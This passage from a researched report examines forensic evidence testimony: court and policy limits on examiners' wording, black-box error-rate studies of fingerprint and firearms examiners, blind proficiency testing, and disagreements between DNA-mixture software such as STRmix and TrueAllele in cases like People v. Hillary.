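The most recent guidance for federal judges is the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), a chapter in the 2025 *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. According to the chapter, examiners need data on how rare the features are to justify even a softer phrase such as "strong support". The chapter leaves out hair, which had its own section in the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011). The stated reason is that hair raises some of the same issues as the techniques covered.

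| Reform | Force | Wording it rules out or discourages |
|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, 2009 | Advice | Claims of unfailing certainty; "individualization"; "to the exclusion of all others" |
| PCAST, 2016 | Advice | Any accuracy better than studies have shown; "match" and "identification"; claims that features are unique |
| Justice Department language for hair, 2018 and 2020 | Binds the department's examiners | One person as the source; a statistical weight; a zero error rate |
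| FBI testimony policy | Binds FBI examiners | Case counts as a sign of accuracy; "reasonable degree of scientific certainty" |
| Justice Department statement, 2021 | Policy position | Nothing |
| Rule 702 and its drafters' note, 2023 | The rule binds federal courts; the note guides them | Absolute certainty or "reasonable degree of scientific certainty" from a subjective method |
| Reference Manual, 2025 | Guidance for judges | "Match" where it implies a common source; "strong support" without data; probabilities drawn from the examiner's own casework |

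### Training and experience as grounds for firm conclusions

Practitioners can fairly object that people who compare patterns for a living see things others miss, and courts have consistently accepted this skill as specialized knowledge. The drafters of an earlier version of Rule 702 wrote in 2000 that they did not mean to rule out experience alone as a basis for expert testimony. The National District Attorneys Association, which represents prosecutors, built on this in its response to PCAST, arguing that some forensic methods rest on experience instead of science and don't need validation studies.

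For hair, the Justice Department could also cite tests in which examiners clearly did better than guessing. In one blind study, an examiner linked 100 questioned hairs to the right 100 samples. Gaudette gave three trainees one questioned hair and samples from 100 people. All three found the right person, though one also picked a second person. In a test with hairs from twins and triplets, two examiners correctly excluded 47 and 49 of 52 samples.

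But skill at sorting hairs does not justify a firm statement about whose hair it is. The trainee who chose two people had included someone who was not the source. In the twin study, one examiner failed to exclude five of the 52 samples and the other failed to exclude three. The department accepts in its own paper that comparison alone cannot identify a person. It also maintains that linking a hair to the wrong person is a limitation of the science rather than an error, since some people's hair looks alike. That is fair to the examiner, but it does not help a defendant who has been wrongly linked to a hair.

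Malone's testimony illustrates another weakness of relying on experience. Casework seldom shows examiners their mistakes, so thousands of cases can make them more confident without making them more accurate. A second examiner's agreement doesn't rule out error, because both may have learned the same mistake in the same course. In its 2017 reply to critics, PCAST noted that none of them had named a way besides empirical testing to establish that a subjective method works. The Supreme Court had already held in *Kumho Tire* (1999) that the reliability requirement also applies to technical experts, though it left open what they should show.

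Ted Hunt, the Justice Department's adviser on forensic science, made a better argument. He agreed that examiners' methods need empirical testing but thought PCAST's idea of an acceptable test was too narrow. It is fair to ask how many imperfect studies add up to a good one, and that is very different from claiming that experience needs no testing.

### Adoption by 2026

The FBI now monitors its examiners' testimony and sends hairs that look alike under the microscope for DNA testing. DNA testing has probably done more good than any rule about wording, because it can show that the examiner was wrong. But the Justice Department's rules apply only to its own witnesses, so an examiner from a state or city laboratory can ignore them even in federal court.

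Some judges had restricted testimony before the 2023 amendment. In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), a Washington, D.C. judge allowed a firearms examiner to say only that the pistol could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case. That year, a federal judge in New York barred the word "match" in another firearms case. Others were more lenient. In 2022 a federal court in Florida found a fingerprint expert "barely" qualified and left the objections to the jury. The amendment's drafters have since explicitly rejected that approach. Federal judges can still admit, exclude or limit expert testimony, so the wording a jury hears still depends on the judge.

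National standards have advanced slowly. The Justice Department let its National Commission on Forensic Science expire in 2017, after the commission said that the phrase "reasonable degree of scientific certainty" has no scientific basis. A separate body, the Organization of Scientific Area Committees, keeps a registry of approved standards for laboratories. Three of its scientists called some of these standards "vacuous" because they require a laboratory to have a procedure without specifying what a good one is. Other standard-setters replied that the standards were an improvement and could be revised.

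Hair comparison is still in use. A crime laboratory's *Technical Procedure for Microscopic Hair Analysis* (2025) covers comparing questioned human hairs with known samples. Cole and colleagues believed in 2023 that at most 17 states had begun reviewing their own hair cases, and no state had published results.

For people already in prison, legal relief depends largely on the state that convicted them. The Justice Department promised not to raise time limits or similar procedural objections when federal prisoners sought new trials over faulty hair testimony, but FBI examiners had given most of their testimony in state courts. In Massachusetts, George Perrot became the first person in the country to win a new trial because the science of hair comparison had changed, without DNA evidence that cleared him, according to the Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Hair Microscopy* (2018). Courts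 fully exonerated him in 2017. Between the FBI's announcement and July 2023, 27 people convicted partly on hair evidence were exonerated.

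## Error-rate studies of fingerprint and firearms examiners

Fingerprint and firearms examiners can cite black-box studies of their error rates, which hair examiners lacked when lawyers questioned them. The false positive rates in these studies range from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 24. Much of that variation comes from how researchers designed the tests and counted the answers, so a witness can quote a published rate accurately and still overstate certainty.

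### How researchers build a black-box study

For a firearms study, researchers fire the pistols themselves and record which cartridge case came from which gun, so they know the right answers. Each examiner receives questioned items along with known ones and decides whether they share a source. The answer can be an identification, an exclusion (firearms examiners say "elimination") or an inconclusive. These are called "black box" studies because they don't examine how the examiner reached the answer. The researchers then calculate the false positive rate and the false negative rate, which is the share of same-source pairs that examiners wrongly excluded.

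Many older firearms studies used a closed set, in which every questioned bullet came from one of the guns on the examiner's list. Someone who always picks the closest match will score 100 percent on such a test. In a real case the right gun may not be on the list, and then the closest match is wrong. PCAST's 2016 report pooled four closed-set studies and found 2 false identifications in 10,207 definite answers, about 1 in 5,000. In a Miami-Dade study, two of the 15 questioned samples came from a gun that was not on the list. On those two, examiners made 4 false identifications in 192 definite answers, or 1 in 48.

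PCAST found only one well-designed firearms study. Researchers at the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory sent 218 examiners 15 separate comparisons each, ten of them between different guns. The examiners made 22 false identifications and 1,421 eliminations, a false positive rate of 1 in 66. PCAST required more than one such study to call a method valid, so it concluded that firearms comparison did not meet its standard.

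A few examiners also made most of the errors. Five of them made 20 of the 22 false identifications, so they were wrong on about 40 percent of their different-gun comparisons. The other 213 made two between them. A juror who hears only the average, "1 in 66", doesn't learn which group the witness belongs to.

### Why PCAST wanted jurors to hear "1 in 18"

For fingerprints, PCAST relied on two studies. FBI scientists and collaborators published the first in 2011. In it, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints. To make the non-matching pairs realistic, the researchers searched a database of 58 million people's prints for similar ones. The examiners made 6 false identifications in 3,628 definite answers, or 1 in 604. In the second study, which the Miami-Dade police completed in 2014, examiners made 42 false identifications in 995 definite answers, or 1 in 24, even though the researchers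 had not searched for similar prints.

The Miami-Dade researchers thought that 35 of the 42 errors were probably clerical. Excluding those lowers the error rate to 0.7 percent. PCAST refused to exclude them, because researchers should not discard errors after seeing the results. Counting them also seems right for a jury's purposes, since a clerical mistake in a real case can put the wrong person on trial.

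PCAST also wanted jurors to hear the upper 95 percent confidence bound, which is roughly the highest error rate reasonably consistent with the data. That bound is 1 in 306 and 1 in 18 for the two fingerprint studies, and 1 in 46 for the Ames firearms study.

The reason is easiest to see when a study finds no errors at all. If the true error rate is p, the chance of a clean record in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

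(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

Zero errors in 100 tests is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3 percent, since an examiner with a 3 percent rate would make no mistakes in 100 tests about one time in twenty. By the same standard, zero errors in ten tests is compatible with a rate of up to 26 percent.

### Three ways to count an inconclusive

PCAST's error rates exclude inconclusive answers, which are common in firearms studies. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023), 228 examiners made 1,811 comparisons with cartridge cases from pistols that had been in general circulation. They made only six errors, five of them false identifications, but gave 382 inconclusive answers (21.1 percent). Their answers were inconclusive in 6.5 percent of comparisons when the cartridge cases came from the same gun and 35.9 percent when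 they came from different guns.

Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs from different sources and give 10 false identifications, 300 inconclusives and 690 exclusions. The error rate depends on what happens to the 300:

| Treatment of inconclusives | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate answers, not errors | 10 / 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Left out | 10 / 700 | 1.4% |
| Errors | 310 / 1,000 | 31% |

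At a rate of 1.0 percent, examiners would wrongly link ten of every 1,000 innocent people whose pistols go to the laboratory to a crime. The argument for this figure is that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim that could be false. But examiners can lower the rate by answering "inconclusive" whenever a comparison looks hard.

PCAST preferred 1.4 percent because evidence against a defendant usually comes from an examiner who reached a conclusion. It gave the extreme example of a method that, in 1,000 tests, produces 990 inconclusives, 10 false positives and no correct answers. Reporting a 1 percent error rate for that method would mislead a jury, since every conclusion was wrong. However, leaving out inconclusives removes many of the hardest comparisons. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its guidance on medical tests, calls it inappropriate to discard unclear results.

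The chance that a given identification is wrong also depends on the base rate, as it did with the 1,000 pistols, so the 1.4 percent figure does not measure that chance.

The 31 percent figure comes from a procedure in the same FDA guidance. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues, 2024) recommends calculating the rate twice, once as if every inconclusive were an identification and once as if every one were an elimination. The true rate must lie between the two results. Cuellar has compared an inconclusive to a student's non-answer on an exam, which a teacher would not mark as correct. But the examiners called those 300 pairs inconclusive, so 31 percent would be the true false positive rate only if they would have called all 300 matches when pressed. It is still the correct figure for the share of innocent gun owners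 the laboratory failed to clear.

Applying the three counts to the different-source comparisons in the main studies shows how much rides on the choice:

| Study | Inconclusives not errors | Left out | Inconclusives as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI fingerprints, 2011 | 0.15% | 0.17% | 11% |
| Miami-Dade fingerprints, 2014 | 3.0% | 4.2% | 32% |
| Ames cartridge cases, 2014 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 35% |
| FBI cartridge cases, 2022 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51% |
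| FBI bullets, 2022 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66% |
| Cartridge cases, 228 examiners, 2023 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 36% |

Guyll and colleagues instead calculate how much evidence an inconclusive answer provides. Examiners gave that answer for 6.5 percent of same-gun pairs and 35.9 percent of different-gun pairs, a likelihood ratio of about 0.18 (0.065 / 0.359). They were therefore more than five times as likely to answer "inconclusive" when the guns were different. If both possibilities were considered equally likely beforehand, an inconclusive answer raises the chance of different guns to about 85 percent. An examiner who reports only "inconclusive" may leave the jury thinking that the comparison was neutral when it favored the defendant.

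Part of the reason is that some laboratories forbid eliminations based on fine marks alone, however different the marks look. In this study, 18 percent of the examiners never eliminated anything. The evidential value of an inconclusive result therefore depends on the laboratory's rules, and a jury would need to know them.

### Volunteers, missing answers and 37 pistols

The 2022 figures in the table come from an FBI study of 173 examiners and 8,640 comparisons. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports a false positive rate of 0.656 percent for bullets and 0.933 percent for cartridge cases. The examiners were volunteers, and of the 256 who expressed interest, only those willing to do a lot of extra work stayed in. PCAST cites Koehler's point that better examiners are more likely to take part. If so, the study would understate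 the profession's error rates.

Many participants returned only some of their answers. Cuellar and colleagues report that more than 30 percent of the data were missing. Suppose examiners return 700 of 1,000 comparisons and make 7 errors, a rate of 1 percent. If they would have been wrong on 5 percent of the other 300, the rate for all 1,000 would be 2.2 percent. Nobody knows whether examiners in the FBI study skipped the harder comparisons, but the researchers did not adjust for this.

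The number of guns matters as well, because pistols differ in how clearly they mark a case, even when they are the same model. The FBI's cartridge cases came from 37 pistols. Depending on which Beretta had fired the cases, examiners eliminated from 26 to 86 percent of different-gun pairs. Testing more examiners doesn't make up for having few guns. Monson and colleagues gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.548 to 1.57 percent for cartridge cases. Cuellar and colleagues calculate that an interval that allowed for differences between guns would include values of 18 percent or more. This doesn't make 18 percent likely, but 37 guns were too few to rule it out.

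Cuellar and colleagues examined 28 firearms studies and found serious flaws in all of them. They therefore regard the error rate as unknown, which does not mean it is high.

### Tests that examiners recognize

Accreditation bodies require laboratories to test their examiners regularly. Most laboratories buy the tests from companies such as Collaborative Testing Services, whose president said in 2015 that "easy tests are favored by the community." Error rates on the company's firearms tests are usually 1 percent or less, and examiners cite their perfect scores in court.

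*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a 2023 test by the company that had very different results. About 280 examiners compared four questioned bullets with bullets from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun, and one came from an obviously different type of gun. On the other three, examiners made 161 false identifications in 840 answers (19.2 percent), and about half of the answers were inconclusive.

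The Association of Firearm and Toolmark Examiners investigated, ruled out swapped samples, and blamed the examiners' decisions. Some had let irrelevant information influence them, some had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusives and guessed, and some had treated a lack of disagreement as agreement. Scurich and Albright think this explanation puts too little blame on the tests and the discipline, because tests that nearly everyone passes can't show who is good at the job.

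The 19.2 percent shouldn't be presented to juries as the profession's error rate either, because the test in effect measured how examiners did on a single pair of guns. All three of the harder bullets came from the same gun, so an examiner who got one wrong probably got the others wrong too, and only about 60 people made the 161 errors.

Every participant in these tests also knew someone would check the answers, which could change how much similarity an examiner demands before declaring an identification. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* notes that researchers know little about where examiners set that threshold in real cases. To address this, PCAST proposed blind proficiency testing, in which a laboratory slips samples with known answers into ordinary casework, and hoped large laboratories would widely adopt it within five years.

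The Houston Forensic Science Center began blind testing in firearms in December 2015. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report 51 blind cases with 570 determinations and no unsatisfactory results. However, examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3 percent of the comparisons that had a definite right answer, so the laboratory evidently did not count those answers as unsatisfactory. Even with no unsatisfactory results, the upper bound on their rate is about 0.5 percent if the 570 determinations were independent, and 5.7 percent if each case counts as one trial.

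In March 2026, Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* covered a dispute over what Houston's data show. In 2025, Scurich had published an analysis with Peter Stout, the laboratory's head, and others of cases in which examiners recognized that they were being tested. The laboratory gave examiners a gift card for spotting a test and charged them a dollar for wrongly suspecting a real case. One examiner recognized a test because the gun smelled too old. Examiners who knew they were looking at a test were 43.5 percent more likely to answer "inconclusive". If this holds elsewhere, examiners in black-box studies avoid some errors by answering "inconclusive" where they would reach a conclusion in casework.

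Guyll told Undark that several issues prevent firm conclusions from the data. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, said that comparing one laboratory's checks with national studies was "comparing apples to oranges", and the journal that published the analysis is investigating concerns about it. The numbers are small, as only three of 11 examiners spotted the tests for each type of evidence, and those three may be more cautious than the others. Samples that look odd enough to reveal the test may also be harder to compare.

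Blind testing is still the best available way to learn how examiners perform in normal work. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes how Houston built its program without a substantial budget increase. Smaller laboratories would find this harder, especially those without separate quality-control staff. Monson and colleagues ruled out a blind national study because research rules require participants' consent and test samples could get mixed up with real evidence. Houston ran its program as quality control instead. Realistic samples remain difficult to make, because a bullet fired into a water tank looks much cleaner than one that has gone through a person and hit a wall.

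### The examiners' reply

Monson and colleagues argue that their error rates may be an upper limit for casework because they deliberately chose pistols made one after another, which can leave very similar marks, and steel cartridge cases, which take marks poorly. This is reasonable for those guns, but none of the 28 studies that Cuellar and colleagues reviewed reported using damaged or corroded guns, which also turn up in real cases.

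The Firearms and Toolmarks Subcommittee of the Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC) responded to PCAST with a list of additional validation studies. Cuellar and colleagues considered these studies in their own search, and the ones they included had the same flaws as the other studies in their review.

Laboratories usually have a second examiner check an identification, and Kaye asks whether it is fair to quote an error rate without correcting for this. The Justice Department suggested to PCAST multiplying the two examiners' error rates. In the Miami-Dade fingerprint study, that would change the error rate from 1 in 24 to 1 in 576. There is some evidence that checking helps, since a second examiner looked at 15 of the 42 false identifications in that study and didn't repeat any of them.

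Multiplying the rates assumes that two examiners' mistakes are unrelated, but PCAST objected that a pair of prints that misleads one examiner may well mislead another. In practice, the second examiner also often knows what the first one concluded. Scurich and Albright describe a 2024 case at Rhode Island's crime laboratory in which three examiners agreed on an impossible identification, since the items differed in features that depend on the type of gun. Fifteen checks without a repeated error are too few to show that such errors are rare, because the upper bound on their rate is still 18 percent.

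### What judges let firearms examiners say

For decades, firearms examiners told juries that a particular gun, and no other in the world, had fired a bullet. *Judging Firearms Evidence* draws on a database of more than 300 US rulings from over a century, more than half of them issued since 2009. Most judges who have become skeptical still let examiners testify but limit the wording they can use.

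In *United States v. Tibbs*, a D.C. murder case, the laboratory had conclusively identified the defendant's pistol, but the judge allowed its examiner to say only that the pistol "cannot be excluded". Prosecutors in a later case before the same judge asked outside examiners to check the laboratory's report that one gun had been used in two killings. The outside examiners found that two guns had been used. The laboratory's own examiners looked again and agreed, but after meeting with managers they reported "inconclusive". An audit found that managers had acted to conceal the errors. The laboratory lost its accreditation in 2021, and the city disbanded the laboratory's firearms unit.

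In 2023, Maryland's highest court limited examiners to saying that bullets or cartridge cases are "consistent or inconsistent" with those from a particular gun. In *Ineffectiveness of the “Consistent with” Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*, Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025) consider that limit ineffective. The Department of Justice had complained in 2021 that courts were relying on PCAST's claims to restrict examiners.

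Limits on wording alone also leave jurors unsure how strong the evidence is, as the word "consistent" did with hair comparisons. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, examiners were about 177 times more likely to declare an identification when the gun was the same than when it was different. If the false positive rate were really 18 percent, the ratio would be only about 5. An examiner could say "cannot be excluded" in either case, and a juror who isn't given an error rate can't tell which ratio is closer to the truth.

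According to Undark, courts were still divided over firearms examiners' testimony as of March 2026. Some had barred it entirely, while others followed precedent and allowed it.

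## DNA-mixture software and the experts who report its likelihood ratios

DNA analysts can give a jury a number, often a likelihood ratio in the millions or billions, whereas firearms examiners usually give a word such as "identification". When a sample contains DNA from several people, a computer program usually calculates that number. Two established programs can return very different ratios for the same sample, and the jury may hear about only one.

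Laboratories had good reason to adopt the programs, because human judgment of mixtures had been unreliable. PCAST describes a 2011 experiment in which Dror and Hampikian gave 17 DNA examiners a mixture from a gang-rape case in Georgia. The two original analysts knew that one suspect had implicated another, and they reported that they could not exclude the second man. Of the 17 examiners, who knew nothing about the case, one agreed and 12 excluded him. In Texas, after laboratories changed how they calculated mixture statistics, one figure changed from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36.

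### From peaks to a ratio

Forensic DNA tests examine about 20 places in the genome, called loci, where a short sequence repeats a different number of times in different people. Each version is called an allele and is numbered by its repeats. At each locus, everyone inherits one allele from each parent. The laboratory copies the DNA and runs the copies through an instrument that shows each allele as a peak. More DNA gives a higher peak, and the height is measured in relative fluorescence units (rfu).

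In a mixture, one person's peaks can mask another's. In tiny samples, a real allele may also fail to appear (drop-out), a stray one may turn up (drop-in), and copying the DNA leaves small false peaks, called stutter, next to the real ones.

Probabilistic genotyping programs, such as STRmix and TrueAllele, weigh the possible explanations instead of picking one:

1. The analyst prepares the data and states how many people contributed. Most programs ignore peaks below a height threshold, because low peaks may be noise. TrueAllele models the noise instead.
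2. The program proposes a set of genotypes (a pair of alleles for each contributor), along with how much DNA each person left, and predicts the resulting peaks.
3. It compares the prediction with the real peaks and repeats this for a very large number of proposals. Genotype sets that predict the peaks well get large weights.
4. It uses the weights to compare two hypotheses, for example that the DNA came from the suspect and one unknown person, or from two unknown people. This step also requires the frequency of each allele in a reference population.

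In symbols, the likelihood ratio is

LR = Σ wⱼ P(Sⱼ | suspect contributed) / Σ wⱼ P(Sⱼ | suspect did not contribute)

where Sⱼ is one possible set of genotypes and its weight wⱼ is the probability of the observed peaks if that set is right.

Suppose that at one locus, a mixture contains DNA from the victim, who has alleles 11 and 12, and one other person. Besides the victim's peaks, there is a small one at 15. The other person could have 11 and 15, or 12 and 15, with the shared allele hidden under the victim's. The program gives each of these genotypes a weight of 0.4. It gives 0.1 to two copies of 15, and 0.1 to 15 plus any allele that dropped out. If every allele has a frequency of 10 percent, the denominator of the likelihood ratio is 0.031. A suspect with 12 and 15 gets a ratio of 0.4 / 0.031, or about 13. A suspect with 15 and 17 gets only about 3, because that match requires the 17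 to have dropped out.

Suppose the threshold had hidden a fainter peak. If the analyst lowers the threshold and a peak appears at 17, only one genotype fits well, and the second suspect's ratio rises to about 50. If the peak appears at 18 instead, his ratio falls almost to zero. If the new peak is noise, either change in the ratio is a mistake.

Modest differences in the likelihood ratio at each locus can produce a huge difference in the overall ratio, because the ratios for separate loci roughly multiply. An average of 3 over 21 loci gives about 10 billion, and an average of 2 gives about 2 million.

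The ratio also depends on the number of contributors the analyst assumes. In a San Diego case that began in 2020, an analyst assumed that five people had left DNA on a handgun, and STRmix returned a likelihood ratio of 540 million for the defendant, Francisco Ortiz. Criminal Legal News also transposed the conditional, reporting that Ortiz was 540 million times "more likely than not" to be one of the five.

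### One plastic bag, two programs

The best-documented disagreement comes from a federal drug case in California, in which the defendant asked for DNA tests on the packaging. William Thompson, a law professor who advised the prosecution, reports in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023) that STRmix and TrueAllele both favored the defendant. STRmix calculated that the results were 24 times more probable if he had not contributed DNA than if he had. TrueAllele put the figure between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

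The programs had worked from different data. The laboratory's threshold of 40 rfu left STRmix with 24 peaks at 14 loci, while TrueAllele used 210 peaks at 21 loci. The developers of both programs later reran STRmix with other settings. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023) gave the TrueAllele developer's account in their *Commentary on* Thompson's paper. Perlin heads Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele. The STRmix developers gave their results in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023).

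| Analysis of the same bag | Times more probable if the defendant did not contribute |
|---|---|
| STRmix, threshold 40, as the laboratory reported it | 24 |
| STRmix, threshold 90, run by Cybergenetics | 3.35 |
| STRmix, threshold 20, run by Cybergenetics | 30.5 million |
| STRmix, threshold 10, run by Cybergenetics | 4.8 million |
| STRmix, threshold 25, two contributors, run by its developers | 125,000 |
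| STRmix, threshold 25, three contributors, run by its developers | 20 |
| STRmix, threshold 10, three contributors, run by its developers | 4 |
| TrueAllele | 1.2 million to 16.7 million |

For someone who starts at even odds that the defendant contributed DNA, a likelihood ratio of 4 against contribution lowers the probability to 20 percent. A ratio of 24 lowers it to 4 percent, and a ratio of 1.2 million lowers it to less than one in a million. All of the runs can be explained without a software bug.

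The difference in data explains much of the disagreement between STRmix and TrueAllele. Perlin and colleagues conclude that it explains all of it, since STRmix came close to TrueAllele once it had more peaks. But more data didn't always strengthen the result in their own runs, where STRmix gave a weaker exclusion with 54 peaks than with 38. Thompson also blames modeling choices and an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used at some loci. Cybergenetics replies that a validation study supports the procedure.

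### Which number belongs in the report

A report that gives only "24" doesn't show that the figure depends on the threshold and the number of contributors, or which end of a range it came from. STRmix produces a range of plausible ratios, and laboratories normally report the lower end. This is cautious when the evidence points to the defendant. When the ratio is below 1, however, the lower end is the *strongest* exclusion in the range, and STRmix didn't show its users the upper bound. The developers mention a reported ratio of 0.11, or about 9 to 1 for exclusion, so the 24 was probably the lower bound. They accept that which bound to use is an open question, and would rather report the best estimate.

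Thompson recommended that analysts rerun such samples with other thresholds and an extra contributor, and report any large differences. The developers strongly objected. They argue that a rerun can show that the ratio changes, but only tests on samples with known contributors can show which ratio is right. Borrowing an analogy from the forensic scientist Charles Berger, they say that you can learn nothing about tomorrow's weather from two conflicting forecasts until you know each forecaster's record. They also warn against "LR shopping", in which an analyst who dislikes a result tries other settings. By their count, Thompson's reruns would leave the analyst with 12 numbers to explain to a court.

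They are right that the analyst shouldn't choose a preferred result after seeing them all. That is a reason to decide in advance which reruns to do in every case, but it doesn't justify withholding a sevenfold or millionfold change from the court. A jury that can't use 12 numbers can still use a main result and a sentence on how much the likelihood ratio changes under other reasonable assumptions.

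For the number of contributors, the developers point to a method that combines the answers, a weighted average using the probability of each number given the DNA profile:

LR = LR₂ × P(two contributors) + LR₃ × P(three contributors)

With their figures for a threshold of 25, LR₂ is 0.000008 and LR₃ is 0.05. If there were even a 1 percent chance of a third contributor, the weighted average would be about 0.0005, and the ratio favoring exclusion would fall from 125,000 to about 2,000. The developers think two contributors are much more probable than three, and STRmix's own function for combining results for different numbers of contributors gave about 17,000. An extreme ratio depends on the assumption behind it, and a small doubt about that assumption can make the ratio much less extreme.

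No jury had to sort this out. The prosecutor dropped the more serious charge, and the defendant pleaded guilty to a lesser one.

### People v. Hillary

In October 2011, someone strangled 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in Potsdam, New York. Prosecutors charged Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had been in a relationship with the boy's mother and briefly lived with them. According to the county judge's decision in *The People of the State of New York v. Oral Nicholas Hillary* (Catena, 2016), the state police laboratory excluded Hillary from every sample it could compare except scrapings from under the victim's fingernails, where it could neither include nor exclude him. The laboratory sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software gave inconclusive results. The prosecution then turned to John Buckleton, a co-developer of STRmix, which gave a likelihood ratio of about 300,000 in favor of Hillary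 having contributed DNA.

The police laboratory had never validated STRmix on its own equipment, so Buckleton had to get some settings elsewhere. He set the drop-in rate to zero, though a higher rate would have helped the defendant, and used stutter data that he said "did not serve the purpose". He told the court that this was "next best practice". A jury that heard only the likelihood ratio of 300,000 would not have known any of this.

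New York courts first ask whether scientists generally accept a method (the *Frye* test), and then whether the expert applied it properly in the case. Judge Catena found that STRmix passed the *Frye* test, but excluded the result because the laboratory had not validated the software internally. He also excluded a simpler statistic that Buckleton himself said was unfair to the defendant in this case. Hillary was acquitted.

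Cybergenetics, which makes a competing program, says STRmix excluded Hillary at a threshold of 30 rfu and at most others, and included him only at 50 rfu with selected data. If this is right, the threshold changed whether the evidence pointed toward or away from Hillary, as well as how strongly.

The companies then simplified the ruling, much as an expert might simplify a ratio. STRmix's *The People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* begins with the finding that the method is generally accepted. Cybergenetics' *New York judge again precludes STRmix from Hillary trial* (2016) announces that the court "rejected STRmix as reliable DNA evidence". According to the same release, TrueAllele showed that Hillary "was not connected" to the DNA evidence. Perlin had been more careful in an email, writing that Hillary could have contributed a small share of the DNA but that the analysis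 gave no statistical support for this.

### How a sample mix-up caps the ratio

Like a random-match probability, a program's ratio doesn't allow for laboratory mistakes. Suppose R is the program's ratio and e is the chance that a mistake, such as a swapped tube, makes an innocent person appear to match. An innocent person can then match by coincidence, with a chance of about 1/R, or by mistake, with a chance of about e. If true contributors nearly always match, the ratio that the jury should use is

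effective LR ≈ 1 / (1/R + e)

If the reported likelihood ratio is one billion and the chance of a mix-up is 1 in 10,000, the ratio after allowing for a mix-up is 1 / (0.000000001 + 0.0001), or about 10,000.

| Program's ratio | Effective ratio if e is 1 in 10,000 | Effective ratio if e is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 909 | 500 |
| 1 million | 9,901 | 999 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 trillion | 10,000 | 1,000 |

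If two programs report likelihood ratios above the ceiling, one of a million and the other of a billion, the jury should treat them almost the same. The mix-up rate has little effect on ratios below the ceiling, so a ratio of 24 should still count as about 24.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is an illustration. PCAST found that American forensic laboratories don't usually publish their mistakes, though the Netherlands Forensic Institute published a full analysis of its mistakes in 2014. Only mistakes that implicate the suspect count toward e. German police spent years hunting a woman whose DNA turned up at more than 40 crime scenes, until they found that she worked at the factory that made their swabs. Contamination of that kind introduces a stranger's DNA, so it would rarely implicate someone already under arrest. Mixing up a suspect's reference sample with the evidence is more dangerous, and the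 laboratory handles both. A second test on a fresh sample can lower e, but improving the software can't.

Even a ratio that allowed for mistakes would only address whose DNA was in the sample, not how it got there. In *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) point out that people constantly shed DNA and can carry other people's DNA from one surface to another.

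### Small samples and crowded mixtures

PCAST concluded in 2016 that studies supported the programs for mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA. There was little evidence beyond that. The published tests of STRmix on four-person mixtures used only two or three distinct mixtures. PCAST (2017) noted in its reply to critics that Hillary's supposed share of the DNA was about 1 percent.

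PCAST met both developers while preparing that reply. Buckleton agreed that the programs needed testing on different kinds of mixtures. Perlin contended that testing was unnecessary because it was mathematically impossible for his software to implicate the wrong person. PCAST was right to reject this argument. A ratio depends on assumptions about drop-out and stutter that may be wrong, and even correct ratios can be high for some non-contributors. Correct ratios average 1 across all non-contributors, so at most one non-contributor in 100 can get a ratio of 100 or more.

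STRmix's developers answered PCAST with 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories. They compared these with their true contributors more than 10,000 times and with non-contributors 28.25 million times, and concluded that the program was valid well beyond PCAST's limits. This is far more evidence than any firearms study offers. By the same rule about averages, a correct program should give a ratio of a million or more in at most about 28 of the 28.25 million non-contributor comparisons, so hundreds would reveal a problem. For a ratio of a billion or more, the expected number is well under one, so the tests can't distinguish a correct program from a moderately overconfident one at that level. The non-contributor comparisons also reuse the same 2,825 mixtures, 10,000 times each, and the developers ran the analysis themselves, whereas PCAST wanted independent groups to do it.

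Different programs often give similar results. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, reports that STRmix and the open-source program EuroForMix usually produced likelihood ratios within a factor of ten of each other on mixtures. A tenfold difference matters much more when the ratio is 24 than when it is a billion.

In their review for NIST, Butler and colleagues call DNA-mixture software the best available tool for interpreting mixtures. They also conclude that analysts assign likelihood ratios rather than measure them, and that no sample has a single true ratio. Over two decades, studies have repeatedly found that different laboratories reach widely different results on the same mixtures. An overall accuracy figure therefore can't show that the result in a particular case is reliable, which requires validation on samples of similar complexity. When NIST released the draft review in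 2021, it announced that too little public data existed for outsiders to assess the methods. Several laboratories then offered to show the reviewers their validation studies privately. The reviewers declined because the public would only have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratory.

### Source code and State v. Pickett

Outsiders can also ask to read the program. On February 3, 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ordered the trial court in *State v. Pickett* to give the defense TrueAllele's source code, under a protective order, before deciding whether to admit the program's results. The prosecutors asked the court to reconsider. Suarez and Elson argue against disclosure in *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration*.

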